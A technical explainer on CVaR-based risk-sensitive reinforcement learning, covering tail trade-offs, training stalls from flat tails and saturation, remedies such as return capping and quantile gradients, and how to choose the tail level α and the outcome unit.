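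The betting game at α = 20% shows where such savings come from. A jackpot usually guarantees that the final loss will stay below VaR. The plain plan then stops betting even though the odds favour the player, while the two-stage plan keeps betting aggressively because the player can now afford to lose.

In road navigation, the saving was only about three minutes at α = 2%. Rigter's 2022 doctoral thesis, *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, reports no improvement for some pairs of start and destination. The method helps only if the agent can reach a point where a lower-cost course of action still guarantees a total cost within VaR. Such points may be rare on a long drive, because a traffic jam near the end can push the total cost above VaR even when the journey has gone well until then.

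### The price of a safer tail

A removable share of zero can be misleading. At α = 2%, the CVaR-optimal plan for the betting game is never to bet, so the player finishes every run with the original 5 units. The risk-neutral player finishes with about 42 on average, and with nothing in the worst 2% of runs. The CVaR player therefore gives up about 37 units of average winnings to protect a stake of 5 in those worst runs. The removable share is zero because any bet puts part of the stake at risk, but few people would accept this trade.

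The published averages also show how much cost the two-stage plan adds to the other runs for each unit it saves in the tail. For every 1,000 runs of inventory control at α = 2%, it lowers the average cost of the worst 20 by 29.5 compared with the risk-neutral plan, a saving of 590. But the total cost of all 1,000 runs is 14,760 higher, so the other 980 must cost 15,350 more, which is 26 units for each unit saved in the tail. The same calculation gives about 22 for road navigation, 27 for deep sea treasure and 368 for the betting game. At α = 20%, the ratios range from about 2 to 17.

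In road navigation, the two-stage plan makes the average journey 44 minutes longer and cuts the worst 2% of journeys from 316 minutes to 211. That could be a good trade for someone with a plane to catch and a bad one for a company that makes the same trip every day, yet the removable share would be 7% for both. A reviewer who can compute all three plans should therefore look at both the removable share, which measures how much avoidable harm the agent leaves in place through indifference, and the exchange rate, which measures how much ordinary harm it will accept to protect the tail.

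### How far the figures carry over

The removable shares depend on how the plain planner breaks ties. Once a run has left the tail, this planner follows the cautious rule of minimising the worst-case loss. A planner that chose at random among the tied actions would leave a different gap, and so might a learning algorithm that discards runs outside the tail. The 71% is good evidence that a CVaR-optimal plan can leave a lot of avoidable loss in place, but it isn't an estimate of what CVaR agents typically leave. The experiments also don't measure harm to people, because the losses are money, treasure and minutes in a simulation of which the agent has an exact model.

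The planner can also miss the optimal policy, as Hau, Delage and colleagues (2023) prove in *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes*. *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making* presents it as the first algorithm to find globally optimal policies for CVaR in non-trivial MDPs. The planner works out the best action for every value of y and then combines the results, as if the agent could see how the adversary had divided its budget before choosing, but a real agent has to choose first. The planner can therefore report a better CVaR than any policy can achieve, and return a suboptimal policy. Hau and colleagues show this in a problem with a single decision step at α = 50%, and using a finer grid of y values does not remove the error. The method does correctly evaluate a fixed policy.

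Godbout and Durand (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions*, trace the error to conflicting requirements on how the adversary assigns risk. They also construct a problem in which no single policy that depends on y is optimal for every starting α. They advise training a separate policy for each chosen α.

These findings don't undermine the averages in the table, which come from simulated runs rather than the planner's own predictions. They do mean that the planner may not have found the lowest possible CVaR. If a better plan exists, some of the increase in average harm that seems necessary for a safer tail may be avoidable. Proposition 2 relies on the flawed result, but half of Proposition 3 still holds, namely that for any policy, optimal or not, switching to a continuation that can't exceed VaR never raises the CVaR.

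Hau and colleagues note that planners that track the cost so far, instead of y, do not have this flaw. *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity* (2026) does this with a running budget that contains all the past information a CVaR-optimal policy needs. But the running total can take a huge range of values, which makes exact planning slow. Repeating the four experiments with such a planner would show whether the shares stay about the same.

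### Later studies

Later researchers have mostly worked on better ways to optimise CVaR. *Return Capping* (Mead, Costen and colleagues, 2025) comes from the same Oxford group and uses similar betting and driving tasks. Its method trains on every run but counts any return above a cap as equal to the cap. Mead and colleagues prove that with the cap at the VaR of the best policy, maximising the average capped return also maximises the CVaR of returns. The cap makes the agent's indifference explicit, since returns above it earn no extra credit. This indifference can help. In a maze task, a low cap made the agent indifferent at first to the length of its route, which Mead and colleagues think helped it find the safer path. Their results compare only CVaR, so they don't show how much the indifference lowers the average return.

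In *Long-Run Conditional Value at Risk Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Cao and colleagues (2026) apply CVaR to the cost of a single operating period instead of a whole run. They test their algorithm on machine replacement and energy storage, and extend it to an objective that combines CVaR with mean cost. Rigter's thesis suggests a weighted combination of this kind for larger problems, because the lexicographic guarantee needs an exact solution over every state.

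The closest parallel to the two-stage agent is the investor modeled in *Dynamic Portfolio Optimization under CVaR Constraints* (Hu, Pesenti and Shi, 2026), who pursues an ordinary wealth objective but must keep the CVaR of the final loss under a fixed limit. When the limit matters, the investor cuts risky holdings after bad results but keeps them after good ones, and may even increase them near the end. The player who bets aggressively after a jackpot behaves similarly. But this investor cares about ordinary outcomes from the start, so the comparison can't show how much a pure CVaR investor would waste. For now, the evidence on removable cost comes from four simulations by a single group.

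## Recognising when training stalls because bad outcomes are common

The planners in those simulations had an exact model of each problem. An agent that learns by trial and error starts with a poor policy, so most of its early runs may go badly. CVaR gives little guidance at that stage because, when a harm is common enough, making it rarer doesn't change the average of the worst runs. Training can then stall while the agent is still failing nearly all the time.

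### Saturation

Suppose each run either succeeds, with a loss of 0, or fails, with a loss of h, and that the probability of failure is p. Then

CVaR = h × min(1, p/α).

When p is below α, failures make up p/α of the tail and successes make up the rest. Once p reaches α, the whole tail consists of failures, so CVaR stays at h however much higher p goes, a condition called *saturation*.

At α = 5%, cutting an agent's failure rate from 90% to 10% prevents 800 failures in every 1,000 runs but leaves its CVaR unchanged. Cutting the rate from 5% to 4% prevents only ten failures but lowers the CVaR by a fifth. VaR is even less informative because it stays at h until the failure rate falls to 5%, then drops to 0.

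Policies A and B tied on CVaR for the same reason, but in that example the agent was choosing between two finished policies. During training, saturation also removes the signal that would lead the agent from a bad policy to a better one.

### How a CVaR policy gradient works

The standard policy-gradient method for CVaR keeps only the worst αN of the N runs in each batch. For each of these runs, it finds the small change to the policy's parameters (such as a neural network's weights) that would make the run's actions less likely, and multiplies that change by how far the run's loss exceeds the estimated VaR. It then updates the parameters by the average of these changes.

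*Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (Greenberg, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2022) uses the term "blindness to success" for the neglect of all but the worst runs. The training update discourages the actions in the worst runs but never directly encourages the actions in good ones.

That can be enough if the runs it keeps have different losses. If they all have the same loss, none of them exceeds VaR, so every term in the average is zero and the policy doesn't change. The next batch then comes from the same policy and will probably look similar.

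Identical losses are common when a task has a time limit, a fixed penalty or a pass-or-fail outcome. Greenberg and colleagues note that researchers who analysed the method earlier often overlooked the problem because they assumed that losses vary continuously.

### Tail barriers

A policy has a *tail barrier* of width β when the losses in its worst β share are all equal. CVaR averages only the worst α share of losses, so if β is larger than α, all the losses it averages are equal, and a very small change in the policy cannot change its CVaR.

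The learner can still escape by luck, if a batch happens to contain so few runs from the flat stretch that a better run gets into the worst αN. Greenberg and colleagues prove that the probability of this happening at any point in n updates is at most

n × exp(−2N(β − α)²).

With α = 5%, N = 400 and a barrier of 25%, an average batch contains 100 runs from the barrier, and an escape requires a batch with fewer than 20. The probability of even one escape in a million updates is at most about one in 80 million.

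The bound depends heavily on how much wider the barrier is than the tail. Over 250 updates, a 15% barrier gives a bound of about 8%, while a 10% barrier gives one above 100%, which rules nothing out. Larger batches are a common remedy for noisy gradients, but here they make an escape less likely because a larger sample reproduces the flat tail more faithfully.

### The Guarded Maze

Greenberg and colleagues demonstrated the problem in a simulated maze. The agent starts at a random point in the lower-left quarter and has 160 steps to reach a target. It gains 16 points for arriving and loses one point per step, up to 32 points. The short route crosses a zone that has a guard in 20% of runs, and the guard takes a random amount averaging 32 points.

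Crossing the zone therefore loses 6.4 points on average, fewer than the extra steps on the long route lose. So the short route has the lower expected loss, but at α = 5% the long route has the lower CVaR because it avoids the guard. Each learner had 250 updates, with 400 runs per update. The table gives losses in points, so a negative loss is a gain.

| Learner | Mean loss | CVaR |
|---|---|---|
| Risk-neutral policy gradient | −4 | 63 |
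| Standard CVaR policy gradient | 32 | 32 |
| CVaR learner that models the whole loss distribution | 32 | 32 |
| Greenberg and colleagues' method | −2 | 7 |

The risk-neutral agent took the short route. The standard CVaR agent learned to avoid the guard but never to reach the target, so it lost the full 32 points. The third learner belongs to a different family of algorithms but got the same result, which suggests that the problem is not limited to policy gradients.

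At the start of training, about 70% of runs reached the target by the short route and 10% by the long one. The worst runs were those that met the guard and took a large loss, so the standard CVaR learner rightly moved away from the short route. From about the tenth update, the worst 5% of most batches consisted entirely of runs that had neither met the guard nor reached the target. These runs all had the same loss of 32, so the gradient was zero. By about the 15th update, as many as half of the runs in a batch were taking the long route, which was the best one. None of them was ever among the worst 5%, so the algorithm discarded them all. Runs that neither met the guard nor reached the target eventually made up as much as 90% of a batch.

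Stalled training can also produce an agent that works but costs more than necessary. In another of their simulations, the agent decides how many servers to run, and demand occasionally jumps. At α = 1%, the standard CVaR agent kept eight servers running all the time. The agent trained with their method usually ran five and added more when demand rose. Its CVaR was 17% lower than the standard agent's, and its average cost was 33% lower, only 7% above that of a risk-neutral agent. The standard agent's average cost was therefore about 60% above the risk-neutral agent's, and most of this extra cost did nothing to reduce tail risk.

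### Is the objective or the learner at fault?

In the maze, the long route has a CVaR of 7 and staying put has a CVaR of 32, so an agent that minimises CVaR should take the long route. But an agent that took the long route in 94% of runs and stayed put in the other 6% would still have a CVaR of 32. The learner has to stay put in fewer than 5% of runs before its CVaR starts to fall.

Now suppose that the exit is locked in 10% of runs, whatever the agent does. An agent that reaches the target in the other 90% has the same CVaR, 32, as one that never moves, so a perfect optimiser could return either. The objective likewise ignores any other harm that stays outside the tail. There is no reason to expect a better learning algorithm to help here, although it would help in the original maze.

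The two cases can look the same during training, but a developer can tell them apart by running a policy that people would consider better, such as a hand-written route, a few thousand times and comparing its CVaR with the trained agent's. If its CVaR is clearly lower, the learner has failed to find a policy that scores better on the objective. If the CVaRs are equal but the comparison policy has a much lower average loss, the problem is the objective.

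A zero gradient can also mean that training has succeeded. A learner that found the never-bet plan in Rigter and colleagues' betting game would have a zero gradient because every run has the same loss, and it would be right to stop there. Mead and colleagues used a version with six rounds, an 80% chance of winning each bet and α = 20%, in which some betting gives a better CVaR than none. Their standard CVaR learner still ended up with a CVaR close to that of never betting. The training curves for the two games would look much the same, even though stopping at that point is a mistake only in the second.

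### Methods that help the learner

Several methods try to get past flat tails while keeping CVaR as the final goal.

| Method | Change to training | Final objective |
|---|---|---|
| Gradually tightened α | The tail starts as 100% of runs and shrinks to the chosen α | CVaR, after a period with a different objective |
| Return capping | Every run counts, but losses below a threshold count as equal to it | CVaR if the threshold is right |
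| Mixing in a risk-neutral policy | The agent uses risk-neutral behaviour in some states | CVaR |
| Quantile gradients | A second gradient for the same quantity uses every run | CVaR |
| Predictive CVaR Q-learning | Each step counts according to how likely the run is to end in the tail | CVaR |

Greenberg and colleagues tighten α gradually, lowering it in a straight line from 100% to its target over the first 80% of training. At the start, the tail includes every run, so the learner can use the successful ones. But in the maze this wasn't enough. Early on, the learner received runs that took the long route, but it was still almost risk-neutral and favoured the short one. By the time α was low enough to make the short route unattractive, the learner had stopped trying the long one. Greenberg and colleagues also warn that starting from a policy already trained for average return has the same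 drawback.

Combining the schedule with a sampler worked, and produced the CVaR of 7 in the table. The sampler trains the agent more often under bad conditions, such as a guard that appears more often or imposes a larger penalty, and reweights the runs to correct for this. Neither the schedule nor the sampler worked alone. The sampler also requires some control over the conditions in the training environment. In *A Simple Mixture Policy Parameterization for Improving Sample Efficiency of CVaR Optimization*, Luo, Pan and colleagues (2024) consider this unrealistic for many problems.

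Return capping ideally sets its threshold at the best policy's VaR, but this isn't known in advance, so Mead and colleagues use a running estimate of the current policy's VaR. This estimate alone would not end a stall. When the tail is flat, the current VaR equals the loss shared by every run in the tail, and a threshold there would make all runs count the same. They therefore also keep the threshold from rising above a set limit, typically a loss slightly lower than that of doing nothing. With this limit, a run that reaches the target counts as better than one that does nothing.

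They tested this in a harder maze without the 32-point maximum on the step penalty, training each method six times from different random starting points (*seeds*). Return capping found the long route all six times. The standard CVaR learner never produced an agent that reached the target. A CVaR version of PPO, a widely used policy-gradient algorithm, found the long route twice and the short route once, and never reached the target in the other three runs.

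These results depend on the limit. When Mead and colleagues set it to the VaR of the best policy, the maze agents tended to settle on the short route. In a lunar-landing simulation, a limit based on doing nothing didn't work reliably, so they used the CVaR of a risk-neutral agent, which took 400,000 steps to train.

A threshold below the best policy's VaR changes the objective by giving weight to some losses outside the tail, which may be an improvement. In the maze with the locked exit, a threshold below 32 would make the learner prefer a policy that reaches the target in 90% of runs to one that stays put, although both have the same CVaR.

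Luo and colleagues mix a risk-neutral policy with an adjustable one, and the agent learns how much to rely on each in every state. Most moves on the long route through their maze are ones a risk-neutral agent would also make from those squares, so the CVaR learner only has to change the first few. The risk-neutral policy produces successful runs from the start of training, so the tail of the return distribution is no longer flat. The method also worked on two simulated walking robots, which stayed close to their starting point when trained with the standard CVaR learner.

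The approach suits problems where cautious and ordinary behaviour are mostly the same. In the lunar-landing simulation they conflict, because landing on one side is better on average and landing on the other is better under CVaR. When Mead and colleagues tried the mixture there, it converged to the risk-neutral policy.

Since CVaR averages the VaRs within the tail, *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients* adds a gradient for those VaRs. An algorithm can estimate the VaRs step by step from all runs. In a maze with α = 10% and ten seeds, the combined method quickly settled on the long route. The standard CVaR learner failed, and return capping found the long route for only some seeds.

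That comparison may be unfair to return capping, because it appears to have used the best policy's VaR as the threshold, a setting that had worked badly in Mead and colleagues' mazes. Nobody has proved that the new method's VaR updates converge from an arbitrary starting policy.

Kim and Min (2026), in *Predictive CVaR Q-Learning*, train the agent to estimate, at each step, how likely the run is to end in the tail. They weight the reward at that step by this probability, so the agent gets feedback throughout a run and not only at the end. *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity* also spreads the feedback over the steps while keeping the CVaR objective. To counter blindness to success, Kim and Min also randomly vary the loss threshold at the start of each training run, which makes the agent bolder in some runs and more cautious in others.

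Kim and Min report better CVaR and more stable learning, but their proofs assume that no single total has positive probability, which excludes tail barriers. *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients* included an earlier policy-gradient method of theirs, based on a similar idea, in its maze comparison. The method improved at first and then failed.

### What to look for in training logs

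A CVaR curve that has gone flat could mean a stall, saturation or a finished policy. A few other records narrow this down:

- The frequency of each kind of harm across all runs, alongside α. If runs with roughly the same bad loss are more common than α and nothing worse happens, that harm is probably saturated, and its frequency can rise or fall without affecting training.
- The number of runs with a loss strictly above the estimated VaR. These are the only ones that contribute to the standard update. In the Guarded Maze, this number fell to zero after about ten updates.
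- The size of the gradient before the optimiser adds momentum, which carries earlier updates forward and can keep the parameters moving after learning has stopped. Luo and colleagues found that the standard CVaR gradient in their maze was zero most of the time.
- The spread of losses within the tail. If VaR, CVaR and the worst loss are all equal, the tail is flat. When losses include a little random noise they will never be exactly equal, so it is better to compare the spread in the tail with the spread across all runs. A gradient from a nearly flat tail mostly reflects the noise.
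- What the agent did in the runs that the algorithm kept, compared with all runs. Half of a batch taking the long route and none of those runs reaching the optimiser is a clear sign of blindness to success.
- The result for every seed. In a driving simulation, two of the eight agents that Mead and colleagues trained with the CVaR version of PPO never learned to reach their destination. The main graph leaves these two out, and an appendix shows that including them makes the method's average performance much worse.

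## Choosing the size of the worst slice

Designers can use training logs to check whether a harm is more common than α, but not whether α was a sensible level to choose. Many use 5% or 1% because earlier work did. Policies A and C show how much this choice can matter. Over 1,000 periods, switching from A to C avoids one disaster with a loss of 100 but adds 550 moderate harms with a loss of 10 each.

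### The same two policies at every level

| α | CVaR of A | CVaR of C | Lower CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 100 | tie |
| 2.5% | 82 | 78.4 | C |
| 5% | 46 | 44.2 | C |
| 7.9% | 31.6 | 31.6 | tie |
| 10% | 25 | 27.1 | A |
| 20% | 12.5 | 18.6 | A |
| 100% | 2.5 | 7.9 | A |

When α is at most 1.9%, the tail contains only disasters under either policy, so both have a CVaR of 100. An agent that minimises CVaR chooses C when α is between 1.9% and 7.9%, and A when α is higher.

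At α = 5%, the worst 50 periods in 1,000 under A are 20 disasters and 30 moderate harms, with a total loss of 2,300. Under C they are 19 disasters and 31 moderate harms, with a total loss of 2,210. C's total is 90 lower because it has a moderate harm in place of one disaster. The gap stays at 90 until α reaches 7%, when the tail includes all of A's harmful periods. After that, each further period adds 10 to C's total and nothing to A's, so the gap closes after nine more periods.

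A designer who sets the worst slice at 5% instead of 10% out of habit allows the agent to cause 550 extra harms of size 10 to avoid one of size 100.

An agent that minimises VaR switches preferences at different levels. It prefers C only between 1.9% and 2%, is indifferent from 2% to 7%, and prefers A from 7% to 61.9%. Above 61.9%, both policies have a VaR of 0, so it is indifferent again.

Raising α to 10% makes the CVaR agent reject C, but not every policy like C. Among A's worst 100 periods in 1,000, 30 are harmless. A policy with many more moderate harms fills those 30 places and adds 300 to the tail. Each disaster it avoids takes 90 off, so it has to avoid more than 3.3 disasters to come out ahead. The same calculation at other levels gives the point at which the agent would accept a rise in moderate harms from 5% to 60% of periods:

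| α | Disasters avoided per 1,000 periods | Extra moderate harms per disaster avoided |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | any reduction | no fixed limit |
| 7.9% | 1 | 550 |
| 10% | 3.3 | 165 |
| 20% | 14.4 | 38 |
| 25% | 20 (all of them) | 27.5 |

If the worst slice is larger than 25%, the agent would refuse the extra moderate harms even if accepting them eliminated disasters. A risk-neutral agent would never accept more than ten moderate harms for each disaster prevented.

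The middle column doesn't depend on how many moderate harms the new policy adds, as long as there are enough to fill the tail. At α = 10%, the agent demands the same 3.3 disasters whether the policy adds 40 moderate harms or 550. To make the agent count every harm in full, the designer has to set α to at least the combined frequency of all the harms that could occur. For A and C that is 61.9%, and from that level up CVaR ranks the two policies exactly as expected loss does.

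The level α also had a large effect in simulated problems. In Rigter and colleagues' betting game, the two-stage plan finished with 5 units at α = 2% and about 24 on average at α = 20%.

### Between the worst case and the average

As α approaches zero, CVaR approaches the worst loss that the policy can produce, however unlikely that loss is. A policy with one disaster in a million periods would then score 100, the same as A. At α = 100%, CVaR is the expected loss. Levels in between are a compromise between ignoring probabilities and weighting every loss by its probability.

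One way to interpret the compromise is as a limit on the imaginary adversary described earlier, which can multiply the probability of any outcome by at most 1/α. Godbout and Durand call this limit a "perturbation budget". It is 100 at α = 1%, 20 at α = 5% and 10 at α = 10%. At α = 100% it is 1, so the adversary can't change any probabilities.

This suggests a factual basis for choosing α. A designer who suspects that the estimated chance of a disaster could be ten times too low might choose 10%, so that the objective allows for an error of that size. This is probably the best argument for treating α as something an expert can work out, because the choice depends on a belief about the model rather than on how bad each harm is.

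Applying the same limit to every outcome causes a problem. At α = 5%, the adversary raises the chance of disaster under policy A from 2% to 40%. It assigns the remaining 60% to the moderate harm, whose real frequency is 5%, and nothing to the harmless periods. A firm might well be wrong by a factor of 20 about a rare disaster, but it is much less likely to be wrong by a factor of 12 about something that happens every few weeks and appears in its records. Yet the agent is indifferent to further moderate harms because the adversary exaggerates their frequency.

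At α = 10%, the adversary can raise the moderate harm only to 50% and the disaster to 20%, which leaves 30% for harmless periods. The agent is then penalized if those periods become harmful. Uncertainty about disasters may justify a small α, but the designer should check what the same α implies for common harms.

### Why one trained policy can't serve every level

A designer who is unsure about α can't rely on the planner that tracks a running risk level y to train one agent for all levels and let its users choose later. Hau and colleagues describe a widespread belief that solving the problem once this way would provide the best policy for every level. Godbout and Durand's counterexample, built on a problem from Hau and colleagues, shows that this can fail.

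Each run enters one of two branches with equal probability. In the first, the agent has no choice and receives 200. In the second, it chooses among three actions. The cautious action always yields 0. The middle action gains 400 or loses 100, with equal probability. The third action suits an agent closer to risk-neutral.

The best action depends on α:

- below 37.5%, the cautious action
- from 37.5% to 68.75%, the middle action
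- from 68.75% upward, the remaining action

The switch happens at 37.5% because the cautious and middle actions both average 0 over their worst 37.5% of runs. With the cautious action, every run in the worst half yields 0. With the middle action, the worst 25% of runs yield −100 each and the next 50% yield 200 each. Its worst 37.5% therefore consists of 25 runs in a hundred at −100 and 12.5 at 200, which cancel out.

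A different action for each level is a problem because the agent can't tell the levels apart when it has to choose. It sees only y, which the adversary's factor has already changed by then. When α is 25%, the adversary doubles the chance of the branch with the choice. When α is 50%, it leaves that chance unchanged, and when α is 75%, it multiplies it by two-thirds. In all three cases, the agent sees a y of 50%.

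The agent therefore faces the same choice with the same value of y in all three cases, but each case requires a different action. No policy that depends only on the current state and y can be right for all of them. Godbout and Durand find this conflict across a wide range of starting levels, not just these three.

The result applies only to policies that use y as their sole record of risk. An agent that also stored the original α could avoid this particular conflict, and using a separate policy for each level avoids it too. Because of the conflict, a risk setting on a finished agent may not have the effect its label describes.

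### Where the usual levels come from

The habit of using 5% or 1% comes largely from finance. Calculating VaR requires a confidence level and a period over which to measure losses, and Dowd and Blake write that both are "(usually) chosen arbitrarily, but guided by the context". When they wrote, banks and securities firms often used confidence levels of about 95% to 98%, and firms concerned with rare, extreme losses might use levels well above 99%.

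Dowd and Blake trace an early relative of VaR to the economist William Baumol, who in 1963 proposed measuring risk by the mean minus k standard deviations. They describe k as subjective, reflecting the user's attitude to risk. A confidence level reflects that attitude too, but this is less obvious because a figure like 95% looks more like a statistical fact.

Regulators have since put particular levels into rules. In its revised standard for market risk, the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international standards for banks, moved from VaR at 99% confidence (α = 1%) to expected shortfall at 97.5% (CVaR at α = 2.5%). Liu and Wang quote its explanation that expected shortfall captures tail risk more prudently and helps to ensure that banks have enough capital in periods of market stress. This explains the change of measure but not the choice of 97.5%.

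The Basel Committee probably chose α = 2.5% for CVaR because it gives nearly the same result as VaR at α = 1% when losses are normally distributed. With an average loss of zero, the CVaR is 2.34 standard deviations and the VaR is 2.33. But the two measures can rank policies differently when losses come in blocks. A and C both have a VaR of 100 at α = 1%, while their CVaRs at α = 2.5% are 82 and 78.4. An agent whose designer followed the Basel change would therefore switch from indifference between the policies to preferring C.

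Solvency II, the European Union's regime for insurers, bases required capital on VaR at 99.5% confidence over one year. An insurer with exactly that much capital would have about a one in 200 chance of losing more than it holds within the year. At this level (α = 0.5%), policies A and C tie again. The actuary Wang wrote in 2002 that Canada's insurance regulator had adopted CVaR at 95% confidence for segregated funds, an investment product that insurers sell. At that level, C has a lower CVaR than A. None of these four combinations of measure and level ranks A ahead of C.

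Financial regulators chose these levels to decide how much capital a firm must hold, not how a robot should treat pedestrians. But because the levels have a respectable history, a designer who borrows one may assume that somebody has already justified it for a robot's choices.

The literature on risk measures doesn't provide that justification either. Liu and Wang prove their theorems for every level between 0 and 1, and say only that the choice should suit the application. Wang warns that the level significantly affects a firm's financial performance, whichever risk measure the firm uses, and that a regulator who sets the level too high or too low may make markets less efficient. He thinks the best value may depend on what investors could earn in other industries, and calls for more research.

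### Is α just a technical setting?

Engineers and risk managers often choose a level for practical reasons, the most common of which is probably the amount of data. If an analyst has 1,000 simulated runs, CVaR at α = 10% uses the worst 100, but at α = 1% it uses only the worst ten, and one unusual run can change the result a lot. Standard levels also make it easier to compare firms or agents. And when CVaR determines how much money a firm sets aside, the firm needs a level that gives an amount it can afford.

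These are good reasons to prefer one level to another, but they have nothing to do with whether C is better than A. Suppose two analysts each want at least 20 runs in the tail. One has the computing budget for 200 runs and sets α at 10%, so her agent chooses A. The other has the budget for 400 and sets α at 5%, so his agent chooses C. Because his budget was larger, his agent causes 550 more moderate harms for each disaster it avoids.

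A firm might also choose α to fit its capital buffer. If it runs policy A and can set aside 50 per period, it might choose α = 4.5%, the level at which A's CVaR is 50. A poorer firm that can set aside only 30 would need α = 8.3%. If each firm then uses its chosen α in its agent's objective, the richer firm's agent switches to C and the poorer firm's agent stays with A, although neither firm has asked whether the extra harms are acceptable.

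The choice of α can also determine whether anyone has a reason to prevent smaller losses. In Wang's example, an insurer faces ten equally likely losses from $1 to $10. Eliminating all but the largest doesn't reduce the capital it must hold at any α up to 10%. At α = 20%, eliminating the same losses would cut the CVaR from $9.50 to $5.00 and save the insurer $4.50 in capital.

The argument from data is weaker than it looks, for two reasons. One is that developers can estimate a small tail without relying only on the few runs inside it. Pérez Mendoza and Godin (2026), in *Deep catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning*, do this by choosing a lower threshold u and fitting a curve to all the losses above it. The curve is a generalised Pareto distribution, which has a scale σ and a shape ξ that describes how quickly very large losses become rare. If w is the share of runs with a loss above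 u, then

CVaR ≈ u + σ/(1−ξ) × [ 1 + ((w/α)^ξ − 1)/ξ ],

provided that VaR is above u, ξ is below 1 and ξ isn't zero (there is a separate formula for that case).

The fitted values of σ and ξ don't depend on α, which enters the formula only through the ratio w/α, so an analyst can fit the curve once and calculate CVaR at any level beyond the threshold. Pérez Mendoza and Godin tested the method on an agent that trades to offset the losses on a financial position. Their agent traded similarly to agents trained on the ordinary estimate of CVaR under normal conditions and lost less in extreme scenarios, whatever the size of the training sample. The method assumes that the tail follows a smooth curve, which losses in blocks of 10 and 100 don't. If a statistical test rejects the curve at every threshold, the algorithm uses the ordinary estimate instead.

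The other reason is that a level can have plenty of runs in its tail and still not have enough to justify a choice between two policies. A and C differ by one disaster in 1,000 periods. If an analyst simulates them separately, it takes about 150,000 periods of each before that difference is twice its standard error. A few dozen periods are enough to reveal the difference in moderate harms. At α = 5%, the agent's preference depends entirely on the difference that is hard to measure. (Running both policies through the same simulated conditions usually reduces the noise.)

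Comparability is a better argument, because CVaRs at different levels can't be compared. Policy A's CVaR ranges from 2.5 to 100 depending on α. But comparability only requires everyone to report at a common level. A firm can publish its CVaR at 5% so that outsiders can compare it with other firms' figures, and still train its agent with a different level or a different objective.

Sometimes α is a minor setting. If the same policy ranks first at every level anyone would consider, the choice of level affects only the reported figure. And if losses are normally distributed, α has a limited effect on the trade-off. CVaR is then the mean plus 1.75 standard deviations at α = 10% and plus 2.67 at α = 1%. Between those levels, the agent's willingness to accept a higher average in return for less variation increases by about half, rather than switching from refusing 550 extra harms to accepting them.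 But a designer has to compute the rankings to find out whether α is a minor setting, and each level still implies some exchange rate between ordinary harms and disasters, even if it was chosen for purely technical reasons.

### How to choose the level

The choice of α should start with policies that the agent might realistically adopt, including the current policy, a cautious alternative that people already consider reasonable, and the policies that training produces at several levels of α. Two hand-picked policies aren't enough because the agent will search for others, and its best policy at 10% may be very different from its best policy at 5%.

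It also helps to check that the stated α is the one the agent will actually use. Liu and Wang show that when someone takes the tail of a tail, the shares multiply. If one team keeps only the worst 20% of outcomes as stress tests and another then minimises CVaR at α = 5% on those, the agent is minimising the average of the worst 1% of all outcomes, which is a more extreme allowance for risk than either team made.

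The next step is to rank the policies over the whole range of α. An analyst can do this by sorting each policy's simulated losses from worst to best and keeping a running total. Dividing the total at any point by the number of runs so far gives the CVaR at the corresponding α, so one sorted list per policy covers every α. If two policies have the same number of runs, their ranking switches wherever their running totals cross.

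The ranking of two policies can switch more than once as α increases. Policy D, which combines the disasters of A with a harm of 9 in every other period, has a higher CVaR than C up to α = 11%, a lower one between 11% and 67.6%, and a higher one above that. A reviewer who checked only 5% and 100% would wrongly conclude that C always does better. Near a switching point, or at very small α, the analyst should repeat the simulation to see whether the order is stable.

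Each switching point then needs a description that someone without statistical training can judge. For A and C, it could read, "In every 1,000 periods, C causes one fewer disaster and 550 more moderate harms. Any α between 1.9% and 7.9% makes the agent choose C." It helps to say what the harms are, who suffers them, and whether the same people would benefit from avoiding the disaster. Residents who have to walk round a robot every morning may see the trade differently from the company that would have to pay for a serious accident.

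The people who bear the harms, or those who are accountable to them, should decide which trades are acceptable. They don't need to choose a percentage, because the designer can use their answers to specific comparisons to narrow the range for α. If they refuse C, the designer can rule out values between 1.9% and 7.9%. Suppose they are then offered policy E, which has five fewer disasters and 100 more moderate harms than A per 1,000 periods, or 20 more moderate harms for each disaster avoided. If they accept it, α must be below 11.5%, because above that level the agent would stay with A. An α of 10% fits both answers.

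The designer should record the chosen level along with the comparisons and who approved them, because the approval covers only those comparisons. New switching points can appear when the agent gains new options or when the period or population that counts as one outcome changes.

Some reasonable answers don't fit any choice of α. Consider a policy F with one fewer disaster than A per 1,000 periods and 40 more moderate harms. Many people might accept F and refuse C, which adds 550 moderate harms for the same benefit. But F and C both have 19 disasters and enough moderate harms to fill the rest of the tail at α = 7.9%, so the agent's ranking of each against A reverses at exactly that level. The agent rejects both above that level and is indifferent between them below it. No choice of α makes it accept 40 extra harms and refuse 550, so a designer who receives those answers has to change the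 objective itself.

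## Choosing what counts as one outcome

A tail level of 5% is ambiguous unless the designer specifies the unit, because it could mean 5% of an agent's actions, of its runs, of the people it affects, or of the possible totals for a year. Designers often take this unit from the training setup without treating it as a choice, but changing it can reverse the agent's preferences as easily as changing α can.

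### The same policies in smaller and larger units

In a single period, policy C has a lower CVaR than policy A at α = 5%, even though it causes 550 more moderate harms for each disaster it avoids. The table keeps α at 5% and varies only the length of time that counts as one outcome. It assumes that periods are independent and that each harm comes from a single action, with 500 actions in a period.

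| One outcome | CVaR of A | CVaR of C | Lower CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|
| One action | 0.10 | 0.32 | A |
| Half a period | 25 | 27.1 | A |
| One period | 46 | 44.2 | C |
| Two periods | 83.0 | 85.5 | A |
| Ten periods | 145 | 198 | A |
| 100 periods | 590 | 1,113 | A |

C comes out ahead only when the unit is one period. Halving or doubling the unit puts A ahead again, though for a different reason in each case.

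Smaller units are less likely to contain a harm. C causes some harm in 61.9% of periods but in only about 0.12% of actions. When each action counts as one outcome, the worst 5% include every harm that either policy causes, so CVaR ranks the policies by expected loss. Splitting a period in two has the same effect on CVaR as doubling α, so the second row matches the figures for a single period at α = 10%.

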